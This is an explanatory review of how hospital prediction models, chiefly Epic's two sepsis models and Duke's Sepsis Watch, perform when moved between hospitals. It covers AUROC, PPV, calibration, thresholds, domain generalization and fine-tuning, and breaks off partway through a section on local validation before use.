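Epic released its first sepsis model, a penalized logistic regression, in 2018. The penalty keeps the coefficients small to limit overfitting. Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals then used it with the same coefficients. The predictors include antibiotic orders as well as vital signs and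 laboratory results. The model updates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, several times an hour, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
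| Flagged (score reached 6) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% and PPV 12%. By Hoessly's two checks, the alert is useful only if the risk at which a response becomes worthwhile lies between 5.4% (the event rate among unflagged patients) and 12.1% (the PPV). This means the benefit of responding to one true alert must equal the harm of responding to between about 7 and 17 false ones.

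That range assumes that all 843 true alerts were useful, but in most of these cases staff had already given antibiotics promptly. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis, or one in every 38 patients flagged, had not received them promptly. If the alert helps only those patients, it is justified only if each useful alert is worth at least 37 useless ones.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. It considered their threshold suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, but too low for ward doctors and nurses. It added that each health system has to set its own thresholds to balance missed cases against false alerts.

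Epic was right that thresholds need local tuning. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and Michigan's operations committee had chosen it for the hospital's real alerts (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Raising the threshold also can't improve how the model ranks patients. EHRIntelligence described a study in which thresholds of 8 to 10 improved specificity but missed more cases. Clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection one to two and a half hours before a patient's score reached those thresholds.

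Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined the outcome differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used criteria that included clinical signs of infection and organ dysfunction. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins, and called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise.

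### Accuracy before treatment begins

The disagreement about when sepsis begins mattered a great deal. Kamran and colleagues tested the first model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They kept the threshold at 6 and changed only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
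| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as the sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The last row is the most relevant to an alert meant to warn staff. Its PPV of 5% is about the same as the event rate, so flagged patients were about as likely as the average patient to develop sepsis.

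Some of this decline would occur regardless of orders, because less information is available to any model early in a stay. For comparison, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. When they excluded scores after the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model relied partly on what clinicians had already decided. If so, its scores would rise earlier in the illness at hospitals where doctors order cultures and antibiotics sooner, and the same threshold would give more warning at some hospitals than at others.

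The threshold's PPV changed even within one hospital. For scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, the PPV was 12% in the 2021 study and 8% in this one. The lower event rate in the later study (4.9% instead of 6.6%) accounts for most of the drop, since it would have reduced the PPV to about 9% if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same.

### The first model at other hospitals

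Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same model at nine hospitals in one American network, with 806,717 encounters in total. The figures for each hospital appear in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). In order of event rate, they are:

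| Hospital | Event rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

At the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, the model ranked patients only slightly better than chance. The link between more sepsis and poorer ranking was much weaker among the other seven hospitals. For example, hospital E had more sepsis than hospital H but a considerably higher AUROC.

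Label shift alone would not have lowered the AUROC, so the patients must have differed in other ways. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions. Chemotherapy patients may have a fever, a fast heart rate and abnormal blood counts without sepsis, which makes sepsis harder for the model to identify. According to Michigan Medicine's version of the same announcement, Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Those hospitals tend to have less sepsis, though, so better ranking there does not guarantee a better PPV.

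The alert threshold of 6 produced different results in Houston than in Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered two county emergency departments in Houston, where the alert appeared in 4.9% of about 146,000 encounters, compared with 18% of hospitalizations in the 2021 Michigan study. Of the Houston encounters with an alert, 31% involved sepsis, compared with 12% in Michigan. But the Houston definition of sepsis required a blood culture and an antibiotic order, and the 31% includes alerts that came too late to help. The PPV was 7.6% and sensitivity was 14.7% within a six-hour window around sepsis, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

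### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A health system can fine-tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

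*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had fine-tuned the model before using it. To compare the health systems, Wong and colleagues found the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one, using the Sepsis-3 definition throughout.

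| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Event rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

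Michigan would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would have found more than 60% of its cases at Michigan's threshold of 14, but with more false alerts. Choosing a separate threshold for each health system equalized sensitivity but not workload. Michigan had to flag about 19% of encounters to find 60% of its cases, while MetroHealth had to flag only about 5%.

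MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. In Oregon, a quarter of the true alerts came more than 81 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and some of these alerts may have had little to do with the later infection.

The second version was better than the first at all four health systems. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity from 7% to 14%. The second version also kept most of its accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Its AUROCs were then 0.80 to 0.90, well above the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found for the first version in a similar test. All these figures are based on counting each encounter as a single case. When Tuttle, Maas and colleagues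 (2026) counted every score separately in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

### Why the thresholds differed

Wong and colleagues suggest several causes, including when sepsis began. The model did better at hospitals where more patients had sepsis on arrival or soon after. At Emory and MetroHealth, 72% and 60% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to recognize because the patient is already ill with something else.

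The Michigan and Oregon patients came only from large academic hospitals that treat complex cases, and they stayed longer. The median encounter produced 93 scores at Michigan and 83 at Oregon, compared with 16 at Emory and 11 at MetroHealth. A single score above the threshold flags a patient, so a longer stay gives a patient without sepsis more chances to trigger a false alert. This probably contributed to the lower specificity at Michigan and Oregon.

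Differences in blood testing also affected the results. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, because early scores without one are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. They made up 9.8% of sepsis encounters at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% in Michigan. Hospitals vary in how quickly they can take and process blood, so part of this variation comes from differences in routine and laboratory access rather than in illness.

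The 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining patients. If we count the excluded patients as missed, sensitivity falls to about 54% at Emory, 51% in Oregon, 48% at MetroHealth and 42% in Michigan. Staff may well have recognized many of these patients without the alert, since they met the criteria so soon after arrival. But the alert would still find fewer than 60% of all sepsis cases at a hospital, and the shortfall would depend on how fast the hospital's laboratory works.

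The causes are hard to separate with only four health systems, because Emory and MetroHealth had more sepsis in the emergency department as well as shorter stays, fewer scores per patient and a wider mix of hospital types. The four thresholds also belong to four differently tuned models, and the tuning itself may have changed the scale of the scores. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 gave 82% sensitivity for the same version trained at Mass General Brigham.

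The scores run from 0 to 100, but they are not percentages of risk. At Emory, the PPV at a threshold of 37 was 25%. If the scores were well-calibrated probabilities, it would have been at least 37%, because every flagged patient would have had at least that risk. The PPV was also below the threshold at the other three health systems, although only slightly in Michigan. A hospital that has weighed harms and benefits and decided to act at a risk of 15% therefore can't simply set the threshold to 15.

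Every health system in the study fine-tuned the model, so the study can't show how well it would work without fine-tuning, or how much of the improvement over the first version came from the new design and how much from local data. Epic recommends fine-tuning on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. A hospital with 50 emergency visits a day would need almost two years to collect that many.

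The alerts were also live during the study. If they prompted staff to order cultures and antibiotics, more of the flagged patients would have met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the model would have looked more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

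### Epic's other models

Results also vary between hospitals for other kinds of prediction model. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for five models. The sepsis figures are for the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

| Model | Pooled AUROC | Range in the studies | Epic's figure | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
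| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 | 97% |
| Sepsis | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 | 99.7% |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 | 94% |
| Death within a year | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 | 97% |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 | 99% |

I² estimates the share of variation between results that is real rather than due to chance. It was at least 93% for every model, so the pooled AUROC is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. But I² does not measure the size of the differences. Chance variation is tiny in studies with tens of thousands of patients, so even modest differences produce an I² close to 100%. The model for missed appointments has an I² of 99%, although its two results differ by only 0.07. The ranges give a better idea of the size of the differences, though those for deterioration and readmission include studies restricted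 to unusual groups, such as patients with COVID-19 or those having intravenous antibiotics at home.

Most of the studies did not report calibration, and few gave results at a fixed threshold. Two studies of the model for death within a year used the same threshold, 45. Among 215,731 people aged 65 or over in the south-eastern United States, 2.7% died, and the model had a sensitivity of 23%, a specificity of 98% and a PPV of 22%. Among 1,283 patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, 23.2% died, and the model had a sensitivity of 63%, a specificity of 70% and a PPV of 38%. Label shift alone can't explain the differences in sensitivity and specificity. The model flagged a much larger share of the cancer patients, whether they died or survived, presumably because almost all of them had records that suggested a high risk.

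### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch is a recurrent neural network that processes a patient's measurements in sequence. Duke University Hospital developed it with data from 2014 and 2015 and began using it in its emergency department in November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), a team that included some of its developers tested it at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The test covered 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments, two attached to hospitals (Akron and Barberton) and two freestanding (Green and Wadsworth).

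The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four. At Duke it had been 0.882 in the original test and 0.943 in later patients, so the model ranked patients about as well in Ohio as in North Carolina. The preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also gives results at fixed thresholds on the model's scale of 0 to 1:

| | Akron | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
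| Event rate | 3.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.6 | 84% | 82% | 91% | 86% |
| PPV at 0.6 | 20% | 19% | 13% | 18% |
| Alerts per day at 0.6 | 29 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity at 0.9 | 55% | 55% | 58% | 52% |
| PPV at 0.9 | 26% | 26% | 17% | 20% |

A threshold chosen for sensitivity would have transferred well between these departments. All four would have reached 60% sensitivity at thresholds between 0.86 and 0.89, estimated by interpolation. For the second version of Epic's model, the thresholds for the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100.

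A threshold chosen for PPV in one department would not have transferred to the others. If each department had set its own threshold to get a PPV of 20%, sensitivity would have been 76% in Akron, 71% in Barberton and 61% in Wadsworth, but only 27% in Green. Green had the highest AUROC and the lowest event rate. If the event rate had been the only difference from Akron, the PPV in Green at a threshold of 0.6 would have been about 6%. It was actually 13%, which suggests that better separation of patients with and without sepsis partly offset the lower event rate.

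These results show that thresholds can transfer between four departments of one health system, but not that Duke's threshold would work in Ohio. Valan and colleagues list the results at each threshold only for the Ohio departments. Duke also chose its threshold to suit its own staff. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how clinical leaders balanced PPV against the number of alerts and settled on a load of up to four high-risk alerts an hour for one rapid-response nurse. They then reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. A department with three alerts a day has no reason to adopt a limit based on that nurse's workload.

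The Ohio test was also easier in some ways than the tests of Epic's model. It covered only the first 36 hours after arrival at an emergency department, when sepsis seems to be easiest to predict. The second version of Epic's model had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.92 at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, so the two models may differ less than their overall ranges suggest. Sepsis Watch also uses antibiotics and lactate tests as inputs, and its definition of sepsis requires a blood culture order. Some of its accuracy could therefore come from picking up on doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis, as with Epic's first version. Valan and colleagues did not test how well the model works before doctors act on those suspicions.

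## Experiments that train at some hospitals and test at others

Differences in how sepsis alerts perform between hospitals have several possible explanations, because the hospitals often used different versions of a model, different definitions of sepsis, or alerts that were already affecting care. Researchers can control some of these factors by training a model on past records from one hospital and testing it on past records from another. In many of these experiments, the model predicts death, which hospitals record more consistently than sepsis.

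### How much accuracy models lose

The review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* covers 572 studies of models that predict acute deterioration in adult intensive care patients from routine data. Only 84 (14.7%) included external validation. In those, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052), but individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The drop exceeded 0.05 for about half of the models.

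The average may be too optimistic, because developers may not test a model elsewhere if they expect it to do badly, and these untested models could lose more performance. The tests also drew on few sources of data. MIMIC, a database from a single Boston hospital, appeared in 80% of the validated studies, and 43% used only MIMIC and eICU, a database of American intensive care units.

A model can also lose much of its usefulness at a new hospital even when its AUROC falls only slightly. In the 2019 sepsis competition mentioned earlier, AUROC generally fell only mildly at the hospital system whose records entrants had not seen. The organizers also used their own score, which rewarded warnings from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis to 3 hours after it. By that score, using the models at the new hospital system was worse than making no predictions.

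Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, measured the loss under more uniform conditions. From 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals in eICU, they picked the ten hospitals with the most stays. For each one they fitted a logistic regression to predict death in hospital from 14 variables recorded in the first 24 hours, then tested it at the other nine. Every model used the same number of stays, so sample size could not explain why some transferred better than others.

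In the median pair of hospitals, the AUROC was 0.018 lower at the target than among held-out patients at the source. In the middle half of pairs, the change ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032, and the calibration slope at the target ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. Models trained at the hospital with the most stays had a larger median AUROC loss of 0.087. That hospital's death rate was far lower than elsewhere, so a training sample of the same size contained fewer deaths to learn from.

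Some of the miscalibration would have occurred without any transfer. Each model was trained on about 1,470 stays, which at typical death rates would include roughly 60 to 140 deaths. That is few for 14 predictors, and overfitting alone could have pushed the calibration slopes below 1.

Singh and colleagues also set a threshold at each target hospital's death rate and counted the deaths the model missed. They compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with all other patients. In the middle half of hospital pairs, the share of deaths missed differed between the two groups by 5 to 17 percentage points. The group with the higher share varied from pair to pair, and neither the AUROC nor the calibration slope predicted where the difference would be large.

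### Which differences between hospitals matter

The data differed significantly between every pair of hospitals. Singh and colleagues looked for the variables responsible with a causal discovery algorithm, which uses patterns of statistical dependence to separate variables that differ directly between hospitals from those that differ only because another variable does. Age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory measurements differed directly. Region, number of beds and teaching status explained some but not all of these differences.

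The overall difference between two hospitals' data was only weakly related to how much performance a model lost. One likely reason is that a small difference in a predictor the model relies on can do more harm than a large difference in one it barely uses. Bertsimas and colleagues found a closer relationship among six liver surgery centres, but they compared outcomes as well as patient characteristics.

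A model may also transfer well in one direction and badly in the other. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto. Their neural network predicts each day whether a patient will die within two weeks. To look for dataset shift without using outcomes, they compared the distribution of the model's outputs at the source and target hospitals. They found a significant shift when they moved a model from community to academic hospitals, but not from academic to community hospitals. In the move to academic hospitals, the AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients it rose by 0.07, while average precision fell by 0.26.

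Subasri and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may come from community hospitals admitting more patients from nursing homes, and from differences between urban and suburban areas. But the academic hospitals also supplied more than twice as many encounters, so a model trained on them had more data to learn from, whatever the mix of patients.

When two of the Toronto hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests, Subasri and colleagues detected no shift, perhaps because troponin affects few of the model's 91 predictors. At another hospital, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after the number of D-dimer tests and of BNP tests (a marker of heart failure) changed. For this model, how often doctors ordered a test seems to have mattered more than which version the laboratory used.

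### Good ranking with poor calibration

Huang, Xia and colleagues (*Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model*, 2026) trained a neural network to predict, at the end of an operation, whether the patient will die in hospital. They trained one version on 99,735 operations at Seoul National University Hospital and another on 74,255 at West China Hospital in Chengdu, holding back some patients for testing. They then tested each version at both hospitals.

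The last column of the table uses their fitted calibration lines to calculate the real risk for patients with a predicted risk of 50%.

| Trained in | Tested in | AUROC | Calibration slope | Real risk at a predicted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Seoul | 0.937 | 0.35 | 1.7% |
| Chengdu | Chengdu | 0.907 | 0.40 | 1.6% |
| Seoul | Chengdu | 0.878 | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| Chengdu | Seoul | 0.908 | 0.49 | 2.1% |

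At each hospital, the AUROC of the model trained elsewhere was only 0.029 lower than the local model's. Calibration was very poor after the transfer, but it had also been very poor where the models were trained, so dataset shift was not the main cause. In Seoul, the model from Chengdu even had a better calibration slope than the hospital's own model.

The training method explains much of the problem. Only about 1 in 200 patients died, so Huang and colleagues gave deaths extra weight during training. This makes predicted risks too high, as does training on artificially balanced data. The weighting alone would not produce such low slopes, which suggest that the network also overfitted. The network has 665,029 adjustable parameters and learned from about 400 deaths in Seoul and 200 in Chengdu.

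The thresholds for finding about 80% of deaths among each model's own patients also differed widely, at 0.34 for the Seoul model and 0.025 for the Chengdu model. To find about 90%, both models needed a threshold of around 0.003. About a tenth of the Seoul patients who died therefore had scores between 0.003 and 0.34. Each sample used to choose a threshold contained only a few dozen deaths, and with scores spread so widely, missing a few more of those deaths could change the threshold substantially.

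Calibration can also change without much effect on net benefit. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva et al., 2024) covers models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre. Each hospital had its own models, trained on earlier years and tested on later ones up to 2021, so the study tested performance over time, not transfer between hospitals. The AUROCs did not change significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, mainly at higher predicted risks, but the decision curves did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds of interest.

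Those thresholds were low, at 2.7% for sepsis and 2.4% for delirium in the community hospital, so errors at higher predicted risks had little effect on who got an alert. The researchers had also adjusted the data to give every year the same event rate, so the comparison left out the effect of changing event rates on net benefit.

Staff at the community hospital would still have noticed a difference, because the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the event rate was 1.7% in both years. Even if the model had found every case, the PPV would have fallen from 14% to 10%. This has little effect on net benefit, because at a threshold of 2.7%, one true alert counts as much as about 36 false ones. Five extra false alerts per 100 patients therefore reduce net benefit as much as missing about 0.15 cases of sepsis. The researchers had chosen the threshold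 to make the false-positive and false-negative rates as similar as possible, not because anyone had decided that 36 false alerts were acceptable.

Alerts probably increased because longer records gave the model more findings to process. But records also grew longer at the heart and diabetes centre, where alert rates stayed about the same.

### Training on several hospitals

The simplest way to make a model less dependent on one hospital is to train it on patients pooled from several. If clinicians at one hospital order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient, while those at another order it routinely, the pooled model can't give the order as much weight as a model trained only at the first hospital would. It still gives full weight to relationships that hold at every hospital, such as higher mortality at older ages.

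Singh and colleagues grouped the eICU hospitals into four American regions and moved models between regions. The median AUROC was almost the same as between single hospitals (0.804 against 0.801), but the results varied less, and the median calibration slope rose from 0.85 to 0.97. However, the regional models were trained on 5,000 stays each, compared with 1,631 for the single hospitals, and a larger sample reduces overfitting even if all the patients come from one place. Pike's experiment kept the number of training patients the same, so it is better evidence that variety itself helps, at least for predictors based on test ordering.

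Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, tested pooling data across countries. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, using 311,400 intensive care stays from a Dutch database, a Swiss database, MIMIC and eICU. Models trained on one database lost up to 0.21 in AUROC on another. Models trained on three databases and tested on the fourth often did about as well as the best model trained on a single database, with exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a target hospital usually can't tell in advance which single source would suit it best.

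They also show why a model's AUROC at a new hospital should be compared with that of a model trained there. Their sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC, but a model trained on MIMIC reached 0.824 on MIMIC. The eICU model therefore lacked information that the local data could have provided, even though its AUROC rose.

Rockenschaub and colleagues recalibrated every model on held-out patients from its training databases, but the pooled models still frequently overestimated risk in the database left out of training. Differences in event rate may explain part of this. In eICU, 5.5% of the patients in the mortality test died, compared with 8.7% in the other three databases combined. A model that is right on average for those three will tend to predict too many deaths in eICU, unless its predictors account for the difference. A hospital that adopts a pooled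 model therefore can't assume that the model's threshold will transfer, even if its AUROC does.

### Domain generalization

Ordinary pooled training ignores which hospital each patient came from and minimizes the average error over all patients. Domain generalization methods use the hospital labels during training to look for a model that works similarly well everywhere. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the model's average errors at each training hospital, two of these methods are:

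- Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) minimizes the largest of the errors.
- Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) minimizes the mean of the errors plus β times their variance, where the developer chooses β.

Suppose one model has errors of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50 at three equally large hospitals, and another has an error of 0.32 at each. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average error is lower, at 0.30. GroupDRO selects the second because its largest error is 0.32 instead of 0.50. The variance of the first model's errors is 0.02, so VREx also selects the second model if β is more than 1.

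A third method, correlation alignment (CORAL), uses the network's internal representations of patients, which are the numbers the network calculates from a record before the final prediction. CORAL penalizes the network if the means and covariances of these numbers differ between hospitals.

Rockenschaub and colleagues compared five such methods with ordinary pooled training. The AUROCs for acute kidney injury in the database left out of training show how inconsistent the results were:

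| Training method | Dutch | Swiss | eICU | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |

VREx produced the study's largest improvement, on the Swiss data, but did much worse than ordinary pooling on the other three databases. A developer could not have predicted which would happen. GroupDRO was the safest choice because it was never significantly worse than ordinary training on any of the three outcomes, but it was significantly better in only two of 12 comparisons, by a lenient standard (P < 0.1). The methods had only three training databases from which to learn how hospitals differ, and they might do better with more.

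Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, found similar results for shifts over time. They used intensive care records from the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC database and treated each three-year period as a separate hospital. They also tried unsupervised domain adaptation, which adds records from the target period to the training data without their outcomes. This would suit a new hospital, which has many records before anyone labels them. The table shows their results for sepsis at a fixed threshold of 10%.

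| Training data | Test period | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 65% | 72% | 22% |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 57% | 64% | 16% |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 76% | 68% | 22% |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 75% | 68% | 22% |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 61% | 74% | 23% |

The event rate was 11%, and the oldest model's net benefit fell from 0.044 in its own period to 0.027 in 2017–2019. Ordinary training on a larger and more recent dataset raised it to 0.052. Adding the 1,500 unlabelled patients did not raise it further. For the other outcomes too, the specialized methods performed about as well as ordinary training, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

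One explanation is that some of these methods are designed to remove differences that the model needs. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which matching distributions failed when the event rate, or the relationship between predictors and outcome, differed between settings. In the data that Rockenschaub and colleagues used, 19% of the Dutch stays involved acute kidney injury, compared with 42% in MIMIC. A good model should represent these two groups of patients differently, and a method that forces their representations to match may hide some of what distinguishes patients with kidney injury from patients without it.

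### Fine-tuning and foundation models

If the target hospital has enough patients with known outcomes, developers can adapt the model to them. Subasri and colleagues did this in Toronto by fine-tuning a network trained on several hospitals. They froze all of it except the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a patient into a predicted risk. They then trained that layer on the target hospital's patients, for one or ten passes through the data, and tested the model on other patients from the same hospital. Fine-tuning needs less local data than training a new model because most of the network stays fixed. It can also change how the model ranks patients, because it changes the weight of each part of the representation rather than moving every patient's risk up or down together.

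Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 on average at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained slightly more (0.05) from models trained only on community hospitals, but the standard deviations were between 0.02 and 0.04, so it is unclear which training set was better. Fine-tuning a model for the hospital's type improved results at six of the seven hospitals.

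At the seventh hospital, the best model was trained without data from one of the other hospitals. These two hospitals differed most in their share of patients from a diagnostic group that was mainly people receiving palliative care, and the model was worst at ranking risk in this group. More data can therefore make a model worse if it comes from a hospital with very different patients. Fine-tuning can also make a model less suitable for other hospitals. The more data from community hospitals Subasri and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the worse the model did at academic hospitals. A hospital group that fine-tunes a model at one site should not assume it has improved at the others.

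Subasri and colleagues evaluated these models by AUROC, average precision, sensitivity and PPV. None of these metrics assesses calibration, so the gains don't show whether a threshold based on harms and benefits would have worked better after fine-tuning.

Foundation models for health records extend this approach. Developers first train a large network on many patients' records without outcome labels, for example by having it predict the next entry in a record. They then adapt it to a particular outcome using a smaller set of labelled records. In 2022, Guo and colleagues suggested research on foundation models because similar models had performed well under several types of dataset shift outside medicine.

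Broader pretraining could help a model rank patients at an unfamiliar hospital, but it is less likely to fix calibration. The model learns how common an outcome is, and how a hospital defines it, mainly from the labelled patients. If those patients all come from the source hospital, the model's predicted risks can be wrong at the target hospital for the same reasons that a logistic regression's can be.

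## Validating a model at a new hospital before use

A hospital can find out how well a model works for its patients only by testing it on their data, however the model was trained. Validation starts with deciding what the model is for and ends with deciding whether to use it. The order of the steps matters because an early mistake, such as a wrong unit or a poor outcome label, makes every later result unreliable.

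### Preparing the test

The hospital should first write down who will get the alert, when they will get it and what they will do about it. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) also starts here, because even an accurate model may have no usable place in the workflow. This step reveals a model with the wrong purpose, such as one that predicts sepsis at any point in a stay when the response team can act only on predictions for the next few hours. The hospital should also set pass marks at this stage, such as a maximum number of alerts per shift, before anyone has seen the results. Teams at Duke define outcomes with clinical experts and set targets relative to current practice before they develop a model, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*.

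Staff then check the inputs. For a few dozen recent patients, they can compare each value that reaches the model with the chart. They can also compare the average of each input, and the share of missing values, with the source hospital's figures. These checks catch wrong units, tests matched to the wrong code, and blank fields that mean different things at the two hospitals. If the supplier provides test records with known scores, the hospital can confirm that its installation reproduces them.

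The hospital next defines the cohort and the outcome label. The cohort should include everyone the live model would score. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a live record system, warns about cohorts that exclude patients using information that became available only after the prediction. For example, stays shorter than 24 hours are easy to exclude from past records, but nobody knows at admission which stays will be that short. For the label, the hospital needs a written rule and a review of sample charts to check whether the rule misses cases or depends on local ordering habits.

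### Past records and the silent trial

The hospital can now run the model on past records, keeping the model and the proposed threshold fixed. This is quick and provides many events, so it is the easiest way to discover that a model ranks local patients badly or greatly overestimates their risk. Each score must use only data that staff could have seen at the time. If a blood sample was taken at 8:00 but its result reached the record at 9:30, a test that uses the result as if it were available at 8:00 makes the warning look earlier than it would have been.

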